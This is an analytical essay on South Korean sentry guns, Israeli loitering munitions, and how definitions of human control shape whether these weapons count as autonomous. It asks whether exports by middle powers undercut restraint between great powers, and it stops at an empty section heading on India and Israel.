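# Middle powers as early adopters of autonomous weapons, and what their exports mean for limits on advanced AI

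## Middle powers, autonomous weapons and the question at issue

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Weapons with some autonomous functions go back to the Second World War. In recent decades several states have gone further and built guns, drones and flying warheads that largely find and attack targets by themselves. South Korea, Israel and Turkey were early builders. South Korea built sentry guns, which are fixed guns with sensors that detect and track intruders. Israel built loitering munitions, which are flying warheads that circle an area until they find a target and destroy themselves in the strike. Turkey built armed drones, which have been used in several wars and are sold around the world.

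None of the three is a great power, and most writing on military AI overlooks them. *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2018, described a debate focused on the United States and China, with some attention to Russia. Soliman (2025) described much the same focus in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, a policy note for a Dutch-sponsored commission on military AI. Austin Wyatt's 2022 book *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion* found the same slant in scholarship on how these weapons spread, according to a review of the same name in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

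Great powers gave weapons autonomous functions long ago. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the American line back to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo of the Second World War that homed on sound. Great powers are also building up fast now. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare in September 2026. This narrows the question to why, between the torpedo and the command, smaller states fielded several of the weapons that people now argue about most, and why so many other countries bought from them.

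### Which states count as middle powers

A great power here means a state with worldwide military reach and the means to set rules for others. The great powers are chiefly the United States and China, along with Russia in military matters. A middle power has a capable economy, capable armed forces and an arms industry, but lacks that reach.

Other writers draw the line differently. The Bulletin essay describes middle powers in economic terms, as prosperous, technologically advanced countries with small or medium populations, such as Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea. Soliman describes them in diplomatic terms, as technologically advanced states that align with one or more major powers but keep an independent foreign policy, and lists India, Turkey, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. South Korea is the only country on both lists. France has nuclear weapons and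 a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and India has the world's largest population, so neither population nor nuclear weapons can be what distinguishes middle powers. Reach is a better criterion, though some cases remain awkward.

Israel fits the definition of a middle power, with an arms industry far larger than its size would suggest. It has about ten million people and, most analysts believe, nuclear weapons, which its government neither confirms nor denies. Those weapons may deter an attack, but they do not give Israel bases across the world or let it write export rules that others must follow. Pakistan and North Korea also have nuclear weapons and are not great powers either.

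Turkey decides for itself whom to sell drones to, although it belongs to NATO and one could count its weapons as part of the American bloc's. Soliman describes it as filling a gap left by Western suppliers. Its ambitions are regional, extending from Libya to the Caucasus.

Iran fails the Bulletin essay's test of general prosperity, since sanctions have squeezed its economy for decades. Its arms industry nonetheless builds drones and missiles in quantity, and it supplied attack drones to Russia, a great power, for the war in Ukraine. It qualifies as a middle power on industry and armed forces, but only barely on wealth. Soliman describes middle powers as "balancers" who steady the system, but Iran shows that not all of them do, and the definition does not require it.

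Ukraine is even harder to classify as a middle power. Its armed forces and arms industry qualify it, and fighting for survival has made it one of the world's most inventive drone makers. But it depends on foreign arms and foreign money, and its finances nearly disqualify it. Iran and Ukraine are both borderline cases, so any conclusion that depends on including or excluding either one is suspect.

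### What the weapon does and what a person decides

Autonomy is easier to define by function than as a property of a whole machine. An attack involves searching an area, identifying a target, tracking it, deciding to attack and striking, and a weapon may do any of these on its own. Conn (2025) points out that autonomous functions are everywhere in modern weapons, from navigation and obstacle avoidance to identifying targets, so calling a weapon "autonomous" is not very informative. Most official definitions focus on the decision to attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that American definitions depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets more than on the weapon's technical sophistication.

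Suppose an army places a gun with sensors and a motorised mount behind a fence. The gun scans the ground in front of it, detects movement, distinguishes people from deer and keeps its barrel pointed at any person it finds. The army can run it in three modes.

In approval mode the gun does nothing more until a soldier in a guardroom looks at the picture and authorises a shot at that person. The soldier is *in the loop*. The gun is a semi-autonomous weapon because it searches, tracks and steers by itself but attacks only targets a human has chosen.

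In veto mode, the picture appears with a countdown, and the gun fires when the countdown ends unless the soldier cancels. The soldier is *on the loop*. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It counts as autonomous because it can fire without a human decision, even though the soldier can stop it.

In unattended mode, the crew switch the gun on at dusk and go to bed, and it fires at anyone who enters the strip before dawn.

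All three cases use the same gun and the same searching, identifying and tracking, and differ only in how the decision to attack is made. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, objects to this change because it holds that the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026). The sleeping crew know which strip the gun covers and during which hours, but not whom it will strike.

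The modes are less distinct in practice than in theory. A soldier in approval mode who watches twelve screens at four in the morning may have almost no control if he has got into the habit of pressing yes, while a soldier in veto mode who watches one screen in daylight has real control. States are aware of this problem. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), proposes, among other measures, reducing "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion because a machine made it.

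Since the gun's mode depends on orders, should a rule apply to the orders or to the gun itself? Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, reads the American definition as covering weapons that are both able and authorised to select and attack targets alone. Its example of a weapon that is able but not authorised to do so is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. By that reading the Altius, like the fence gun in approval mode, is semi-autonomous.

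The UN talks took the opposite approach. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the parties agreed basic elements of a definition on the night of 4 September 2026. The United Nations transcript records the chair explaining, hours before the adoption, that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system "is capable of". He added that the group had considered and rejected wording based on the system's purpose or primary function. A fence gun with an unattended mode would then seem to count as an autonomous weapon even on nights when a soldier approves every shot.

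For arms exports, there is a good case for defining autonomous weapons by what they can do, because a buyer gets the gun and its software but not the seller's standing orders. In describing what happened in a war, however, the mode the crew used is what matters. Here, "autonomous weapon" means a weapon that its users actually run in a way that lets it attack without a further human decision. A weapon that could attack this way but is not used to do so is called a weapon with an autonomous mode.

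A second borderline question is how precisely a person must choose the target. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. The UN chair drew a similar line, treating a formation that planners have identified as specific, but not a class of objects within which the system works out what to hit. In a case described in Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then look for the tanks one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander or the drones chose those targets.

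None of these definitions amounts to a ban. Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article on myths about the directive, that American policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the United States described to the UN in 2016 as deliberately flexible.

### Remotely flown drones and targeting software

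People often confuse two other things with autonomous weapons. One is the armed drone, a reusable uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. Soliman gives Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 as an example of an autonomous system, a common but misleading usage. The TB2 has no one on board and can fly a route by itself, but a crew on the ground watches its cameras, picks the target and releases the weapon.

Jamming gives armies a reason to add autonomy to drones, because a drone that needs a pilot is useless once it loses its radio link. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose the targets on Russian airfields, but the drones were semi-autonomous and could correct their course and complete the attack if the signal dropped. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as able to pick its own targets without an operator, which would make it autonomous.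 The two look much alike from the ground (Just Security discusses both).

The other is decision-support software, which sifts images and intercepted signals, often over a far larger area than any gun could cover, and recommends targets to people, who choose among them and send another weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, proposes treating this whole chain of software as a weapon system because it increasingly determines what gets hit. The worry is the same as with the tired soldier in the guardroom, but on the scale of a war. The two still need separate names, because software that recommends targets fires nothing, and states buy, sell and regulate it differently from a munition.

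### Five ways to set the pace

A state can be ahead with a weapon in at least five senses, and arguments about who "leads" often slide from one to another.

A state can invent an autonomous weapon, as the United States did with its homing torpedo. It can field the weapon, meaning that ordinary units have it and train with it. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy, which could detect and attack enemy radars from the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's technical definition. A state can also use the weapon in combat, which shows other countries how well it works. Combat in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh greatly improved the reputation of Turkey's drones. It can produce the weapon in quantity, where one would expect great powers to catch up because size and money matter. Finally, it can export the weapon. Soliman counts export agreements for Turkey's TB2 drone with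 35 countries.

A state that is first in one sense may not be first in the others. It may invent a weapon and leave it in a laboratory, or buy a foreign design and be the first to use it in combat. The senses also matter differently to other governments, which can ignore a prototype more easily than a neighbour's new purchase.

A *pacesetter* is a state whose early fielding, combat use or export of a weapon changes what other states build or buy. Neither invention nor volume alone is enough. Calling South Korea, Israel or Turkey a pacesetter therefore requires some evidence that other states would have acted differently without them. Timing is weak evidence, because a government that orders drones the year after a war in which drones did well may have been persuaded by the war, or may have wanted them for years and finally found the money.

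### Weapon autonomy and advanced AI

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which need very large computing resources to train, whereas autonomous weapons can run on very little computing power. Many air-defence systems that fire automatically still follow simple fixed rules without machine learning. When the Pentagon revised its directive on weapon autonomy in 2023, an official said that not all future autonomous weapons would use AI either (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Wyatt expects autonomous weapons to spread widely because they require fewer resources than earlier military innovations did, while the cost of training a leading model keeps most states out. Limits on advanced chips would therefore not affect automated fence guns, and AI training could continue under a ban on those guns.

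People still argue about autonomous weapons and advanced AI together, and confusion is only part of the reason. Image recognition based on machine learning does make small drones better at finding vehicles. The politics have also merged. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". In June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that also ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive does not cover how the military uses and tests AI. In both fields the most important rivals are the United States and China,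 which tempts people to apply lessons from one field to the other.

Why did states without great-power reach field such weapons so early, and how do their exports affect restraint between great powers? If Washington and Beijing agreed to hold back a capability and a third country sold it anyway, would the agreement still be worth keeping? That depends partly on how much of the forgone trade the third country could take over, and partly on whether the great powers were holding back because of the market or wanted the weapon for themselves whatever anyone else sold.

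## Sentry guns: South Korea

Few countries have built autonomous sentry guns, which target people on foot. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) found three models in the world. South Korean companies made two of them, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II. The third was Israel's Sentry Tech, which the Israeli army set up along its border with Gaza. The same survey counted at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems, which shoot down missiles and aircraft.

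### From detection to firing

A sentry gun first detects people with digital and infrared cameras that sweep a fixed area. DODAAM, which makes the Super aEgis II, says its cameras can pick out a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night.

Software then classifies what the cameras have found, mainly from heat and movement. This can distinguish a person from a deer but, as SIPRI points out, not a soldier from a farmer. The SGR-A1 could reportedly also recognise raised arms as surrender, and the Super aEgis II can reportedly detect explosives under clothing. Air-defence systems have an easier task, because speed and path are usually enough to identify an incoming missile.

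The next step is to challenge the intruder. With the SGR-A1, an operator takes over the gun and speaks to the intruder through its audio equipment. The Super aEgis II has a speech interface that can warn and question the intruder without an operator.

In approval mode, the Super aEgis II stays locked until an operator enters a password, and it fires only on a further manual command. In its other two modes, it can fire without a password or a manual command.

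*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives the SGR-A1 a detection range of about two miles by day and one by night, and its machine gun a range of 800 metres. An intruder walking across open ground would need roughly half an hour to get from the edge of camera range to the edge of gun range in daylight, and about ten minutes at night. That gives a soldier plenty of time to check the camera image before approving fire. The soldier would have far less time if many people rushed at once or a sniper was already close.

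### Why a border strip is easier than a battlefield

Samsung designed the SGR-A1 for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a buffer about 4 kilometres wide and 250 long that has separated the two Koreas since the armistice of 1953. A fixed gun there watches the same ground all year, and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to cross it. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. Its software can detect a person but cannot identify who it is, and this rule makes detection enough. In open battle, civilians, wounded soldiers and friendly troops may all cross the same street, and the gun could not tell them apart by heat and movement.

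Lawyers disagree about whether sentry guns can lawfully fire without a human operator. SIPRI records one view that they could, in a place where civilians are not expected and the use of force would be proportionate, such as the DMZ. Others argue that a gun that cannot tell civilians from soldiers can never lawfully operate this way.

The first view also depends on the zone being emptier than it is. The farming village of Daeseong-dong lies inside the southern half, although Velez-Green writes that the zone has no civilians. North Korean soldiers occasionally walk across it to defect, and South Korean troops also enter it. Bahk (2026), in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*, reports that a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers near the dividing line on 21 September 2026. An unattended gun that treated every human as an enemy could fire on any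 of these people.

### The SGR-A1 on the border

Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence and machinery company, led the team that built the SGR-A1, and the public first saw the gun in 2006. According to *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), an article on the military news site StrategyPage, South Korea spent a year testing armed robots and electronic sensors as replacements for human guards on parts of the border, then halted the plan because the sensors had failed to detect people trying to cross. The project's staff began looking at foreign equipment, probably Israeli.

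The army tried again in July 2010, testing robots at a guard post on the southern side of the zone. Army officials said they would put the robots in guard posts along the whole border if the trial succeeded, according to Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), which cited the Yonhap news agency.

Sources disagree about where and how the SGR-A1 was used. According to the trade site SecurityInformed, Samsung Techwin reported successful deployment along the DMZ and in the Panama Canal Zone. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational. In 2017, SIPRI listed the gun as retired. It added that neither South Korean model had ever been placed inside the DMZ, because the armistice forbids weapons there, and that the army had used the SGR-A1 only experimentally abroad, notably in Afghanistan and Iraq.

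Some of this is a matter of wording, since a gun on the southern fence is "along" the zone but not in it. SIPRI's legal reasoning does not settle the matter either, because both Koreas kept armed guard posts inside the zone for decades despite the armistice. Most likely, the army tested the gun at the border, never deployed it along the length of the border, and had given it up by 2017. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) still presents it as a current example of a weapon with a human on the loop.

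### Could it fire without approval?

Velez-Green, then at CNAS, leans towards thinking that Samsung's sentry gun could decide to fire without a human, though he grants that no outsider can be sure. His main evidence is a remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team. Yoo told the engineers' association IEEE in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot was able to make the decision itself. He also cites a California Polytechnic State University report for the US Navy's research office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and several press and journal articles, all of which describe an autonomous function.

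Samsung denied that the robots could fire without a person. In 2007, according to Popular Science, the company said that someone had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Reports of the army's trial that year are consistent with Samsung's account. Army Technology, drawing on Yonhap, reported that the robot alerted command centres and an operator could order it to fire.

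Velez-Green replies that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an autonomous mode, given the bad press about killer robots on the border. He is probably right, which makes their denials weak evidence, but his argument doesn't show that the mode existed. The word "should" is weak evidence too, since an engineer stating a design rule would use it whether or not the machine could break the rule. The supporting accounts may also be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because writers on the same obscure gun tend to rely on the same few reports.

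Better evidence comes from groups with no reason to protect Samsung. Human Rights Watch (2012) was campaigning against such weapons and would have gained from a working example, but it called the gun a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon and wrote that it fires if a human grants the command. SIPRI found that the gun could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took over, and that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. In its known use, the SGR-A1 was a semi-autonomous weapon. It is still unknown whether its software also had a veto mode, which would matter under the UN group's definition because that definition depends on what a system can do.

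Velez-Green would have welcomed a veto mode. Seoul lies only 35 miles from the demilitarized zone, he argues, and attackers who struck in waves or at several points together could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. A gun that fired unless an operator stopped it would make an attack more likely to fail, and so less likely to happen. He concedes that an operator probably could not stop the first wrongful shooting, only the ones after it. Even one may be too many on this border, because it can start a crisis between the two armies.

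### The Super aEgis II and the customers' lock

In 2010 DODAAM finished the Super aEgis II, a larger turret that can carry a heavy machine gun. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* page lists both manual and autonomous firing. The autonomous capability is not in dispute here, since DODAAM advertised it.

Its use on the Korean border is much less clear. StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing the turrets along the DMZ, with human operators controlling whether they could fire. Army Technology described the border deployment as unconfirmed. StrategyPage (2020) reported that the South Korean army had bought most of the turrets for use on the DMZ, but dated the weapon's introduction to 2015, four years after the site first reported its installation. The 2020 article covered an incident in which North Korean troops fired across the border, by accident according to the North,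 and a "system problem" stopped the South from returning fire with a remotely controlled machine gun.

Buyers abroad are better documented. SIPRI names Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which reportedly use the gun to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure. According to SIPRI, DODAAM originally designed the gun to carry out every step by itself, including firing. Prospective users reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company rebuilt it with approval, veto and unattended modes. According to DODAAM, every user had chosen the approval mode.

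The evidence is too weak to show that engineers want full autonomy and soldiers do not. The claim about users' settings comes from the seller, who gains by reassuring the public, and it dates from 2017 at the latest. The buyers were also guarding air bases in peacetime, where attacks are rare and most people near the fence work there. For them, a wrongful shooting would be far worse than a few seconds' delay. For naval crews with a missile closing on their ship, delay is the greater danger, and SIPRI assumes that they normally run their last-ditch guns in veto mode. Demand for autonomy seems to depend more on how quickly the threat arrives and how bad a mistake would be than on any settled attitude to machines.

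The customers left the weapon's autonomous mode off but did not have it removed, so a government that felt under attack could presumably turn it on. Their choice is good evidence that buyers in peacetime want a human to approve each shot, but we can infer little from it about what they would do in a war.

There is only weak evidence that South Korea led other states to adopt sentry guns. Two known foreign buyers and a few trials do not show that other states changed their plans because of South Korea, and Israel was developing its own gun at the same time. South Korea's guns have probably influenced the debate about autonomous weapons more than they have changed what armies own.

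### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018, KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university, opened a research centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems. Hanwha Systems is part of the Hanwha group, which acquired the SGR-A1 business when it bought Samsung Techwin in 2015. The centre's announced projects included software to support commanders' decisions, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, and object recognition and tracking.

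In April, more than fifty AI researchers from around thirty countries published an open letter organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president, Shin Sung-chul, quickly replied that KAIST did not intend to develop such weapons. The researchers called off the boycott within a week.

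The researchers got what they asked for, but KAIST conceded little. The university gave up something it said it had never planned, and the centre stayed open. Object tracking remained on the centre's list, and it is as useful for a gun that needs human approval to fire as for one that does not. Still, the threat worked fast, probably because a university needs foreign colleagues and students in a way that an arms company does not.

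### A shrinking army

South Korea has an unusually strong reason to want machines guarding its border, because it is short of soldiers. Its birth rate is the lowest in the world, at 0.75 children per woman in 2024, while a stable population needs about 2.1. Most men begin compulsory service at 20, and by 2025 the country had about 230,000 men of that age, 30 per cent fewer than in 2019, The Independent reported. The armed forces shrank from about 560,000 to 450,000 between 2019 and July 2025. That left them 50,000 short of the number needed to stay ready for war, according to Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025).

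The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) reports that the number of conscripts is expected to fall further, from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000 in the coming years. Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, linked that estimate to about 118,000 newborns in 2023. That figure must cover boys only, since the country recorded roughly 230,000 births that year. Those boys will not turn 20 until 2043, so they fit better with the forecast of 100,000 eligible men a year by 2045 that Stars and Stripes (2026) cites.

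In April 2026 the ministry said it planned to cut the troops guarding the front line from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI-based surveillance. Ahn said it had become "physically impossible" to keep hundreds of thousands of soldiers along a fence. The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* reports that the army is also speeding up the rebuilding of guard posts it demolished under a 2018 agreement with the North, and is equipping them with drones and remote-controlled guns. A lack of computing power may delay the plan. The Asia Business Daily also reported that the ministry was well short of the processors AI needs and had no data centre to house more.

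These plans automate surveillance but leave the decision to fire to people. A gun that needs two people, as the SGR-A1 did, saves few soldiers compared with an ordinary sentry post. The savings come when one operator covers many cameras and guns, but Velez-Green notes that people struggle to control several systems at once even outside combat. If 6,000 guards watch the line that 22,000 watch now, each decision to fire may get less attention, even if no one orders the guns into veto mode.

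Other reforms also rely on machines to fill the gap. One proposal would cut rank-and-file service from 18 months to 10 and recruit more long-serving technical specialists (Yi 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*). With the same yearly intake, little more than half as many conscripts would be in uniform at any one time. The ministry also plans to train 500,000 "drone warriors". It first announced 110,000 drones by 2029 for them and the rest of the forces, then cut the number to about 60,000, Shim and Kim reported for Reuters in June 2026.

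The army has begun to reorganise around uncrewed systems under a programme called Army TIGER+. It launched an uncrewed combat unit in January 2026 and a mixed squad of soldiers and robots in July, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). At an exercise on 14 October, drones and uncrewed vehicles went ahead of the troops to search for threats and cross dangerous ground. Two days earlier, the ministry had opened the first of five planned AI centres, where it will train robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and chemical reconnaissance, according to Jhoo's *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026).

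After the September mine blast, General Kim Kyu-ha, the army chief of staff, proposed sending robots and drones into the DMZ in place of soldiers. General Xavier Brunson, the American commander in Korea, agreed, but both wanted thorough testing first. Bahk reports that Kim worried a robot might set off an incident by straying across the dividing line, which a gun bolted to a post on the southern side cannot do.

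## Loitering munitions: Israel

Israel's Harpy flies out to search for its targets, unlike a sentry gun, which waits for people to come to it. The Harpy searches only for radars. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned company, developed it in the 1980s and 1990s to attack air defences, which use radar to find the aircraft they shoot at.

### How the Harpy finds its target

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a survey of 24 loitering munitions, describes how the Harpy works. Before launch, its crew choose an area and the radar frequencies it should respond to. The Harpy flies there by itself, following a preset route or satellite navigation, and circles. It can stay in the air for nine hours. When it picks up a signal on one of those frequencies, it dives at the source and explodes. If the radar goes silent first, the Harpy can break off the attack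 and resume circling.

The crew decide to destroy any enemy radar that appears in a given area during a given period, but they do not choose which radar to attack or when. IAI presents this as an advantage because buyers can launch the weapon without knowing where the target is.

Many analysts treat the Harpy as the clearest early example of an autonomous weapon. Unlike the SGR-A1, the first Harpys apparently had no operator to approve anything after launch, because IAI added a data link for choosing targets remotely only in the early 2000s. Under the UN chair's distinction, "radars on these frequencies" is a class of objects, not an identified target. The Harpy does not seem to need machine learning to select its targets. Bode and Watts found mentions of AI for only two of the 24 weapons they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

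Bode and Watts could not verify whether any army has run the Harpy autonomously, so it counts here as a weapon with an autonomous mode. IAI still advertised it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), and claimed more than 40 years of operational experience. That would put the Harpy in the field by 1985, several years earlier than other accounts do, so the company's claims about its combat record deserve some caution.

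### Why radars are an easier case than people

The Harpy attacks air-defence radars. Hardly any civilian object emits the same signal, so a match on the right frequency is strong evidence that the target is military. No comparable signal shows whether the people a sentry gun detects are military targets. A radar's crew can surrender, but the Harpy attacks the equipment, so its designers never had to make it recognise a person.

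The ICRC's proposed rules reflect this difference. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to objects that are military by nature, such as air-defence radars.

A radar's frequency does not reveal who owns it, and a buyer's own forces or a neutral ship may use similar radars. Armies also park radars beside apartment blocks, which a Harpy cannot detect. Bode and Watts want limits on how long and over how wide an area such weapons may search. They also want a person to assess each attack as it happens, which would rule out the Harpy as IAI advertises it. That assessment would protect many civilians in a city, but few in a desert or on the open sea where everyone knows the front line. Much of the tolerance for the Harpy probably rests on the assumption that armies will use it away from civilians.

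### The Harop and its operator

IAI began work on a successor, the Harop, in the late 1990s and unveiled it at an Indian air show in 2009. It is larger than the Harpy and carries a 23-kilogram warhead, according to FlightGlobal. The main change is a camera that sends video to an operator. The Harop flies itself to a holding area, where the operator picks a target and orders the attack. The operator can also call off the dive and try again.

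The Harop needs an operator because of the targets it is built to attack. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) lists tanks, command posts, supply depots and uncrewed boats as well as air defences. The first four don't have to emit a signal. A supply depot can look like any other warehouse, and a command post may be an ordinary house. Software of the early 2000s could not have identified such targets reliably, and IAI advertises the operator's role as a way of "avoiding collateral damage".

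The later weapon gave the human more control, although people often assume that each new generation of weapons takes some away. South Korea's Super aEgis II changed in the same way after its customers asked for safeguards. In both cases the engineers could already automate the attack, and they restored human control because somebody wanted it.

Bode and Watts disagree about the overall trend, arguing that automation in loitering munitions has already weakened human control. Operators launch many of these weapons without knowing where or when they will strike, and may then do little more than approve what the system finds. This concern is fair when an operator has seconds to accept a target that software suggests, but it applies less to the Harop. Its operator sees the target on video and can change his mind, unlike an artillery crew firing at map coordinates.

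The newer Mini Harpy, which IAI announced in 2019, is a better reason to doubt that human control will keep growing. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes a 50-kilogram weapon that combines the Harpy's radar seeker with the Harop's camera. IAI offers it with either a man in the loop or "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". In its brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025), the company also advertises automatic search and engagement of "targets of all types". IAI does not say whether the autonomous option covers objects that only the camera can see. If it does, the Mini Harpy goes well beyond the Harpy, because it would have to recognise a vehicle by its appearance. If the option covers only radars, the weapon is a smaller Harpy with a camera added. Either way, the buyer now chooses the amount of human control, and IAI went on selling the older, fully autonomous Harpy.

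### Israel's path into drones

Israel's first drone squadron dates to 1971 and mainly gathered visual intelligence, according to *Israel’s drone force goes deep into Iran after years in the shadows* (Ganot, 2026). Soviet-supplied missiles along the Suez Canal had made it dangerous to send crewed aircraft to take photographs. Israel's first drones for the job were American Firebees. Accounts of Israel's drone program usually start later, with the war of October 1973, when Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in under three weeks, most of them to missiles and guns on the ground. The war gave Israel a much stronger reason to invest in drones, and Israeli companies were soon building their own.

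Those drones proved their value in June 1982 in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. They watched the Syrian missile batteries, and decoys tricked the Syrian crews into switching on their radars. Missiles and crewed aircraft then destroyed most of the nineteen batteries in an afternoon. In the years that followed, IAI developed the Harpy, which combines much of that operation in one expendable aircraft. It searches, waits for a radar to switch on and strikes it. This appealed to a small air force that could not easily replace its pilots.

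*Clear Warning*, a 2026 commentary by James Page for RUSI, the London defence institute, traces the Israeli weapon back to a German decoy drone and loitering munition. Israel's claim to be early therefore rests more on fielding and selling the weapon than on inventing it. Armed drones that return to base came later. Ganot dates the first, the Hermes 450, to 1993 and its first operational use to 2006.

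Exports mattered from the start because Israel's own forces buy too little to keep a production line busy for long. Bode and Watts list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers of the Harpy, and Chile as a suspected buyer. The sale to China later caused a dispute with the United States. South Korea and Turkey later built their own uncrewed weapons, though they might have done so without buying the Harpy.

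Israel's claim to be a pacesetter is still much stronger than South Korea's. By 2023, companies in as many as 24 countries were making loitering munitions, according to research that Bode and Watts cite. The United States, a great power that usually supplies Israel with weapons, may become a customer too. *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI’s HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems* (Singsit, 2026) reported in June that an American company would manufacture all three weapons and market them to the US military under a sales agreement, which does not amount to an order.

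### Azerbaijan, 2016 and 2020

The best-documented combat use of Israeli loitering munitions has been by Israel's customers. During fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, footage appeared to show an Azerbaijani Harop overhead. Armenia's defence ministry said that a Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. Bode and Watts describe this as the suspected first use of a loitering munition in combat, and *Time* raised the possibility that the seven were the first people killed by a "killer robot".

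The weapon probably did not choose the bus itself. The Harpy finds targets by their radar signals, and a bus emits none. By IAI's account of the weapon, an operator must have seen the bus on video and chosen it. Nobody outside Azerbaijan's forces knows how clear the picture was or how long the operator looked at it, so Bode and Watts are right to leave open how good that decision was.

By the war of autumn 2020, Azerbaijan had an estimated 230 Israeli-designed loitering munitions, including 50 Harops. It used them first against Armenian radars and missile launchers, then against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Hikmet Hajiyev, an adviser to Azerbaijan's president, called the Harop very effective. How much of the damage the Harop did is hard to check, because Azerbaijan was also using armed drones, and open-source researchers who counted destroyed vehicles from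 video often cannot tell which type of munition hit them.

One reported tactic closely resembles the one used in the Bekaa Valley. Azerbaijan converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly without pilots and sent them towards Armenian air defences. When the crews tracked the biplanes, the Harops detected the radar signals and dived on the radars, according to the analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote. If this is right, those Harops found their targets much as a Harpy does, perhaps with nobody choosing the individual radar.

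IAI's own descriptions suggest that the Harop has no radar seeker. The company lists only a camera seeker for it and presents the Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar seeker. Without a radar seeker, a Harop cannot home in on a signal by itself. Operators may have used other equipment to locate the radars and then pointed the camera at them. The Harops Azerbaijan used in the 2020 war may also have differed from the current model. Bode and Watts suggest that the Harop may be able to strike without human assessment but that its users keep a human in the loop. Nobody has confirmed an autonomous attack in this war.

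Azerbaijan's other two types, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker, were smaller and raise the question of people as targets more directly. Aeronautics intends its 13-kilogram Orbiter 1K for use against "soft-shell and human targets". Early press coverage described it as able to scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently, but later accounts describe an operator flying it or watching its video throughout. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". The operator selects a target by dragging an icon on a screen and can abort until two seconds before impact, so the SkyStriker is semi-autonomous despite Elbit's description.

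### India and Israel since 2025

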